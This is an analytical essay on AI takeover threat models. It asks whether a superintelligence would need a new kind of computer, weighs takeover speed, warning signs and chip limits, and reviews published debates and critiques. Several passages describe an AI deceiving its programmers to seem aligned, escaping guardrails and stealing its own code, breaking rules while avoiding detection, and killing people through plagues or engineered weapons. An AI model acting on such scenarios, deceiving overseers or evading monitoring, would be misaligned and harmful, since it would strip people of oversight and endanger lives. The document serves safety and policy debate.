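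Christiano still expects fast change. He thinks the world will become unrecognisable within years of AIs having a large impact, with a real chance that it takes months. He also thinks AIs might go from working only in research to controlling robots everywhere in less than a year. If so, a superintelligence without a new computer would be delayed by less than a year. He gives no calculation for the robot estimate, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson and Hadshar's view that building millions of humanoid robots would take years.

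Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, gives about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A fast takeoff skips the four-year doubling. But if AIs suddenly became much more intelligent, they would still have the same factories as the day before. They would need the new computer to turn that jump in software into independence from people almost at once.

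Long preparation can still end in a sudden attack. The AIs in AI 2027 build robots for years before they release weapons that kill most people within hours. Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that a takeover would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. Removing the new computer from the argument therefore makes it less likely that people would die soon after a superintelligence appeared, but hardly changes how sudden an attack would be.

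### How much warning

An AI that had to rely on robots would need mines, power stations and fabs that ran without people, and these are hard to hide. With the new computer, most of the preparation might fit in a laboratory. Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as having "two very different branches", one through humanoid robots and the other from superintelligence to nanobots, and says it is hard to be confident that the second is very unlikely. Counting the world's robots would give no warning of the second branch. If that branch were impossible, the count would be a much better warning sign, though it could still miss an AI patient enough to start from a few robots and a solar panel.

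Seeing the robots would not tell people what the AIs wanted. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that deceives its programmers by changing its behaviour to look better aligned. He expects this problem to appear naturally only at a high level of intelligence, and guesses that about half of a superintelligence's other problems would first appear after this one. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. Neither argument depends on how the AI gets its computers, so people could watch a robot economy grow for ten years and still be wrong about the AIs' intentions.

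They might also see the danger and fail to act. Christiano thinks there won't necessarily be a "fire alarm" for AI, and that people probably won't agree about the risk until AIs already pose a serious danger every year. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would meet such a challenge, and he became less confident after seeing the response to COVID.

### Fast, middling and slow takeovers

In one online exchange, a participant sorted takeover scenarios by how soon the AI gets its own computing. The participant thought the crucial question was whether self-copying microscopic factories could free an AI from human infrastructure, which would make it more likely to attack soon after escaping human control. Another participant suggested how people should respond in each case.

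| Scenario | How the AI becomes independent | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Fast ("foom") | It becomes far more intelligent and gains its own infrastructure very quickly | Pause AI development beforehand, because events would be too fast to control |
| Middling ("thump") | It gains partial independence more slowly, for example with the help of a country that nobody can conquer | Keep up in the arms race, using AIs that people can control |
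| Slow ("whimper") | AIs gradually make people irrelevant, until nobody can turn all of them off | Give people trustworthy AI assistants and improve their own abilities, for example with brain implants |

The person who proposed the sorting thought the middling scenario most likely. He thought it might lead to something like a cold war between people allied with a rogue AI and people whose AIs were under control, so he wanted countries to agree in advance to unite against any nation caught working with a rogue AI. A third participant added a scenario called "splat", in which two sides each believe they would win a war, and the fighting destroys supply chains so thoroughly that nobody can rebuild them. An AI that could make computers only in fabs would also lose that war, unless it could run on salvaged hardware for a very long time.

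Another commenter observed that measures against a fast takeover have almost nothing in common with measures against a gradual loss of influence. The new computer therefore matters for policy even if it hardly changes the overall probability of disaster. People who expect a fast takeover have good reason to want development stopped in advance, while people who rule one out can propose rules that governments would tighten as they learned more. An AI good enough at persuasion might prevent that tightening, however.

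The exchange also included a calculation of how long regulation could delay a takeover in the fast scenario. A takeover in 90 days implies that the AI's resources double about once a week. Suppose nine of ten equally powerful blocs of countries restrict AI and the tenth does not. The AI then starts with a tenth of the resources and catches up after log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 23 days. If the AI's industry doubled only once a year, the same restrictions would delay it by more than three years. Partial restrictions are therefore much more useful if AIs have to rely on robots and fabs.

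The commenter who raised this did not believe in weekly doubling, which would require some way of building things without existing cities, factories and specialists, since shipping parts alone takes days. He thought an AI starting from current technology would have to go through many intermediate stages, which would take time however intelligent it was.

### Years among people

An AI that needed people for years would have to keep working alongside them, and if it secretly broke rules the whole time, its risk of being discovered would grow. Suppose it breaks one rule a week and has a 2% chance of being caught each time. Its chance of going undetected is then about 35% over one year (0.98^52) and about 4% over three. An AI that simply did its job well, while companies gave it more and more responsibility, would not run this risk. Long dependence on people is therefore a much better protection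 against an AI that has to break rules to gain power than against one that people promote.

In the exchange about solar panels and salvaged chips, Byrnes's critic thought the delay would matter a lot for AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AIs so that people can use them safely even if the AIs have bad goals. If an AI can't quickly replace human industry, a copy that escapes from a company's servers can't achieve much on its own, so defenders can concentrate on the servers. The critic added that people would lose all control once superintelligences could support themselves on personal computers. Whether they could do so depends mainly on how efficient AI software becomes, and Byrnes expects it to become efficient enough.

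The delay would also give researchers more time to align AIs, or make their goals match what people intend. Yudkowsky stresses that this has to work on the first critical try, because a failure with a dangerous enough AI kills everyone. Christiano agrees, but thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments before then, and that any AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research too. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weaker systems would carry over. If he is right, the extra years would help much less, because people would spend them studying AIs that differ in important ways from the dangerous one.

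### Limits on chips

Governments that wanted to restrain AI could limit how many chips the fabs make and who gets them. These limits would still bind an AI that could get computers only from fabs, since all its new hardware would have to come from a small number of factories. A new kind of computer that could be made without fabs would let the AI escape the limits.

But even without the new computer, limits on chips are weaker than this suggests. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues, without relying on molecular machines, that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster, because GPUs are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms. He thinks that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others could do so too, and that only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.

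Better software alone could make up for a halt in chip production for some time. Suppose no fab ever made another chip, 9% of existing chips failed every year, and AI software doubled in efficiency every year, roughly the pace that Davidson and Hadshar think plausible. The number of AIs that the remaining chips could run would grow by a factor of 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 each year, or about sixfold in three years. The growth would stop when programmers, human or artificial, ran out of improvements, and the number of AIs would then fall as chips failed. Closing the fabs would therefore do little at first to limit what AIs could do, but would make it much harder for them to outlast people.

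Limits on chips would also somewhat slow an AI trying to invent a new kind of computer, because it would have to do that work on existing chips. With fewer chips it could run fewer simulations and fewer copies of itself, though it would wait just as long for each experiment. Governments that took the possibility of a new kind of computer seriously would have to watch laboratories as well as fabs. One commenter suggested keeping AIs out of biotechnology laboratories, where they could gather the data they needed or influence experiments to learn more. The commenter also proposed a worldwide warning system for technologies that a takeover would probably require, so that people would notice particular experiments. If computers can come only from fabs, a warning system could concentrate on chips, robots and electricity, which governments already count.

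## Do these steps show that the arguments are speculative?

Some people call the case for AI takeover speculative because it involves molecular factories or computers made by algae. They may mean that there is no evidence for these steps, that no evidence could ever count against them, that the people proposing them have made bad forecasts before, or that a story containing them is too strange to believe. Answering one of these complaints often doesn't answer the others.

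### Who owes the evidence

Sceptics mostly want evidence that an AI could make something like today's chips without giant supply chains or many slow experiments. One commenter called this claim central to the story of a sudden takeover.

It is fair to ask for evidence that an AI could do without chip factories. There is evidence for parts of the claim, since algae copy themselves and DNA stores data densely, but nobody has a design for the whole system or an estimate of the experiments it would need. Anyone who says that people will die within weeks of a superintelligence appearing has to show that it could probably do without chip factories.

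Critics also have to support their claim if they say that AIs will need people for decades because chips are so hard to make. They would have to show that every other way of getting computers would fail or take as long, and nobody has shown that either. Someone who just can't rule out a new kind of computer needs much less evidence, but can conclude only that the danger might arrive quickly.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what people would use it to justify. The same commenter favoured precautions against any particular threat if they sacrificed little, but wanted to know whether a threat was realistic before destroying a lot of value to guard against that threat alone. By this standard, if a ban on research into molecular machines would destroy a lot of value, it would need good evidence that an AI could use such machines. A halt to AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares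 want, would also guard against takeover by robots or by persuasion. Its supporters don't have to prove anything about nanotechnology in particular, but they do have to show that the danger as a whole is large enough to justify a halt.

### Could anything prove it wrong?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits any observation. They have a stake in the answer, because they write for the AI company Mechanize and, as they note, their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They dispute the book's account of what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and had children but produced humans who crave ice cream. They expect training to leave AIs with desires that are just as hard to predict.

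Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of an AI directly. They think training is more like learning in a human brain than like evolution. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

Barnett and colleagues also ask what the theory predicts about AIs that already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, which they say fit a theory of "alien drives". The critics reply that people do all of these things. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as weak evidence about its goals, because its training rewarded it for seeming friendly. By that reasoning, the critics say, a colleague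 who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone.

They never mention nanotechnology, and their complaint doesn't depend on it. The ability to make computers from algae would be welcome in AIs that wanted what people want, and ordinary robots might be enough to make AIs dangerous if they wanted something terrible.

The same complaint applies to part of the case for a new kind of computer, however. Researchers can test any particular route. bhauth used chemistry to argue against Yudkowsky's suggestion that enzymes for making diamond might be physically easy, and titotal found that most of the simulated diamond tools, and the one experimental project, had failed. But no experiment can refute the claim that a superintelligence would find *some* way, because a defender can always propose another route, or say the AI would use one no human has thought of.

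Moving to another route is legitimate if the conclusion never depended on the old one. But if learning that diamond machines work would make the conclusion more probable, then learning that they don't work must make it less probable, since today's probability is a weighted average of the probabilities in those two cases. It is therefore inconsistent to count an example as support while it looks feasible and then call it a mere illustration once it doesn't.

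Some defenders reply that a view is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival view. One gave the example of a dog in a burning house. People who expect the fire to kill the dog and people who expect the fire to go out make predictions that conflict early on. But people who expect the fire to burn hotter and somehow spare the dog agree with the first group until the very end. The defender argued that people who fear AI likewise made testable predictions that many others rejected, for example that general AI was possible in their lifetimes and would act as an agent instead of a tool. By this argument, critics who expected the same AI without the disaster made predictions that were no more testable.

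Another commenter thought this missed the ordinary meaning of the word. Looking up could disprove a theory that the sky is green, or a theory that it is not green, but no observation could disprove a theory that it could be either. Another participant pointed out that a claim nobody can test in practice may still be true, and that untestable claims are suspicious when made with high confidence. Barnett's complaint is partly about confidence. In an earlier forum discussion he put the chance of doom this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development.

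That remark applies well to computers made without fabs. The claim that a superintelligence could make them is hard to test, and the much stronger claim that it would do so within weeks is just as hard to test.

Barnett and colleagues would accept predictions about superintelligence that follow from a theory supported by evidence. This is slightly weaker than the standard one reader objected to when their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, that only empirical evidence should count. By Barnett and colleagues' standard, the physical possibility of molecular machines is better supported than the theory of AI motives, because Drexler derived his designs from well-tested physics. But no tested theory predicts how quickly an AI could build them.

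### The forecast for 2010

Critics also say that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, and that he now says much the same about AI.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called nanotechnology "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race", but the danger he had in mind was war between people armed with it. His remedy was to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He called 2010 "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play". He added that AI and nanotechnology might equally well progress more slowly, but that nobody could count on having until 2020.

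He hedged his deadline, but the critics' version has a basis. He took the threat seriously enough to plan his life around it, and he guessed at the time that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, a guess titotal quoted against him. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI had arrived by then.

Yudkowsky has disowned much of his early work, writing of his younger self, "I do not share his opinions," but it is less clear when he gave up this particular belief. A note at the top of his plan, added after he helped found the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in July 2000, calls much of it obsolete. The reasons it gives concern AI, which he had come to think a private team might build with fewer resources than he had expected. His best-known change of mind concerns ethics. He had believed that a superintelligence would discover the correct moral values by itself, if there were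 any, and that he should therefore build one.

One critic of the forecast conceded that Yudkowsky was around twenty when he finished the essay, and that it might be unfair to bring it up. The critic still thought it informative because the old belief was so much like the present one. In both cases, Yudkowsky had thought about the subject a great deal and was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon bring disaster.

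One defender replied that nanotechnology's enthusiasts had mainly overestimated how much effort people would put into it, an error that has more to do with early profits than with physics. Moriarty's single experimental project fits that explanation. But anyone forecasting a technology also has to forecast the effort, and other enthusiasts were too optimistic as well. A LessWrong commenter who was 27 when Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 recalled its speculation that medicine would overtake ageing in that generation. At almost 54, the commenter had seen nothing like it.

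This record is a good reason to distrust confident timetables for nanotechnology, including the idea that a superintelligence would need only weeks. It is a weaker reason to think the machines are impossible. A superintelligence would also do much of the work that human researchers never did, although it would still have to wait for experiments.

The plan contains another mistake that bears more directly on AI. Yudkowsky denied that making a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Companies have since made a lot of progress with relatively simple training algorithms and enormous amounts of computing power. This is some reason to trust his judgement about how AI minds work less. It is little comfort, though, because many companies can use the simpler method.

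### Too many things go right for Sable

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have criticized its plot more than its physics. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review for the law and security site Lawfare, calls the book "vivid and intriguing" but unproven. Kraus thinks nobody knows how hard it would be to give a superintelligence safe goals, whether one with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what people would do before anyone built one.

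Kraus discusses nanotechnology only when he considers whether an AI takeover would succeed. He grants that better simulations and cleverly designed tests could greatly speed up research, but he thinks microscopic self-copying factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

Most of his doubts concern the people in the story. Sable slips past its guardrails, steals its own code and gets into biological laboratories. He says people could make each of these steps harder for a real AI. Researchers could stop when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't follow, companies could protect its code better, and cheap language models could read its memories and emails for signs of malice. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet the company that built it does no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies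 blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague.

These objections would be just as strong if molecular factories were easy to make, because Sable has effectively won before it makes any. Replying that the story is only an illustration does not fully answer them, since any route to takeover has to get past people who may be watching. Kraus still thinks that it is too early for sceptics to declare victory, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

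### What a lower bound has to show

Yudkowsky usually answers doubts about diamondoid bacteria by saying he offers them as a lower bound. He thought of them because he had read Drexler, and an AI much smarter than he is would presumably think of something better. The If Anyone Builds It supplement defends this way of reasoning about the future. A scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many inventions of the next hundred years, but scientists have foreseen some inventions decades or centuries ahead by working out what physics allows.

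A lower bound on what is possible holds only if the example behind it is possible. Algae exist, so they show that a microscopic solar-powered factory can copy itself, whatever chemists learn about diamond. The case for diamondoid bacteria rests on calculations. If such bacteria turn out to be impossible, the lower bound drops back to what living cells can do, and no known cell makes anything like a chip.

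The bound also has to apply to the right quantity. A proof that a machine can exist doesn't limit how long an AI would take to build it. Kokotajlo, for example, was much more confident that a versatile nanofactory is possible than that superintelligences would build one.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Another answer is that we can expect a superintelligence to win without knowing how. A beginner playing the best chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves. Kraus reports a military version of this argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which compares humanity's chances to those of an 1825 cavalry regiment against a modern army. One of their reasons is that the AI could find strategies nobody today can foresee.

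In chess, this confidence comes from a long record of games, and there is no such record of contests between superintelligences and humanity. The Elo rating system uses the chess record to predict that a player rated *d* points above an opponent will average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

Even the best chess program can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. An AI with no way to make computers would be similarly stuck once its chips wore out, however well it planned. But the analogy can't settle whether an AI would have a way to make computers, which is the point in dispute.

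The cavalry comparison has the same gap, because it assumes that the AI already has its factories. A modern army would crush the regiment because it has machine guns, radios and aircraft, which two centuries of industry made possible. A modern general sent back to 1825 with only his knowledge would need workshops, materials and a lot of help to make even one machine gun.

The answer is much stronger against someone who feels safe because they can't think of a way for an AI to take over. To prove that person wrong, an AI would only need to use existing computers, money and people in ways that nobody foresaw.

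### A dozen other ways

Defenders also say that the new computer is one route among many. In a reply to *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post that questioned the use of nanotechnology in arguments about AI, one reader said there were about a dozen technologies an AI might invent or use in a new way, and thought the chance that at least one would work was therefore pretty high.

Whether having many routes makes success likely depends on how likely each one is to work. If twelve independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 93%. But routes that all rely on robots are not independent, because they would fail together. Hacking, bribery or engineered plagues might also give an AI control without giving it any new chips.

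### Whether to mention nanotechnology at all

People who worry about AI have argued among themselves over whether to use nanotechnology as an example. *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") accepts that an AI smarter than humans could take control of the Earth by manipulating people and out-planning its opponents, but describes nanotechnology as less probable than such an AI and unnecessary to the argument. Adding nanotechnology makes the story sound more plausible but makes it less likely, since two things can't be more probable together than either is alone.

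The writer, who had worked in materials science, compared building molecular machines to making any LEGO structure by shaking a bin of bricks blindfolded. The writer said that physicists who met the idea without explanation would see its supporters as "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics", and felt nervous about showing the literature to colleagues.

"An AI kills everyone with nanotechnology" is less probable than "an AI kills everyone", but giving the specific story as an example doesn't change the probability of the general claim. The example can still damage the argument's credibility, even when the logic is sound.

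Some readers of the post defended nanotechnology on its merits, because life is already a kind of self-assembling molecular machinery. But a reader who worked in biology pointed out that cells build nearly everything from a few dozen standard parts, that perhaps a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have a wrong amino acid somewhere, and that the whole system spends a great deal of energy maintaining itself. Physics might therefore allow remarkable machines that look much more like cells than like Drexler's factories.

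As a young man, Yudkowsky ranked people by "future shock level", the level of technology they felt comfortable with, and advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels. He considered nanotechnology suitable for introductory articles, but not the vastly superhuman minds he called Powers. He also warned that journalists would quote any exciting paragraph without the argument around it, as happened with the diamondoid bacteria in the MIRI essay.

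He has kept the example anyway, partly because a plague would leave the AI without factories. He also worried that if he talked about pandemics instead, people would imagine a Hollywood plot in which heroes defeat the disease and find the AI's hiding place. He wanted them to understand that in real life they would simply fall over dead.

For people who doubted nanotechnology but wanted a concrete story, another commenter described a pandemic in which the AI rations a medicine to the few workers who maintain its hardware. Listeners seemed to find this more convincing and less like science fiction than a story about nanotechnology. The commenter also thought people understood fairly easily that a film's happy ending proves nothing about real life, but accepted Drexler's machines much less easily.

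The commenter said they had tried this on fewer than ten people. Suppose nine people had heard each story, and seven had accepted the medicine version while four had accepted the nanotechnology version. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The trial also measured only what persuades people, not what an AI could do.

A third approach in the same discussion was to explain separately how an AI could kill people and how it could survive. Pandemics would answer the first question, and ordinary robots, controlled somewhat better than they are now, would answer the second. Listeners might decide that humanity could defend itself against such an AI, but the person proposing this approach thought that doubt much less harmful than the impression that the main danger is far-fetched science fiction.

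Anyone who thinks nanotechnology is a real possibility has a reason to keep it in the argument. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's scenarios might happen sooner than Christiano's and be harder to see coming, which matters for deciding what rules to ask for, even though they persuade fewer people. A speaker who tells only the slow story because it is easier to believe would leave listeners expecting more warning than they might get.

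### How far the doubt should spread

A doubtful step weakens a conclusion only as far as that conclusion depends on it. Probability gives the rule an exact form. Let *S* be the step and *C* the conclusion. Then

P(*C*) = P(*S*) × P(*C* given *S*) + (1 − P(*S*)) × P(*C* given not *S*).

If a critic's argument lowers P(*S*) and changes nothing else, P(*C*) falls by that reduction multiplied by the difference between P(*C* given *S*) and P(*C* given not *S*). That difference measures how much the conclusion depends on the step.

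Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thought a superintelligence had a 50% chance of being able to quickly make a new kind of computer, and that the evidence on diamond and living tissue persuades her to lower this to 10%. She gives extinction within a year of superintelligence a 30% chance if the AI can make such a computer and a 3% chance if it can't. Her overall estimate of extinction within a year should then fall from 16.5% to 5.7%. She gives extinction within a century a 40% chance with the new computer and a 35% chance without it, because robots would probably do the job eventually. Her overall estimate of extinction within a century should fall only from 37.5% to 35.5%.
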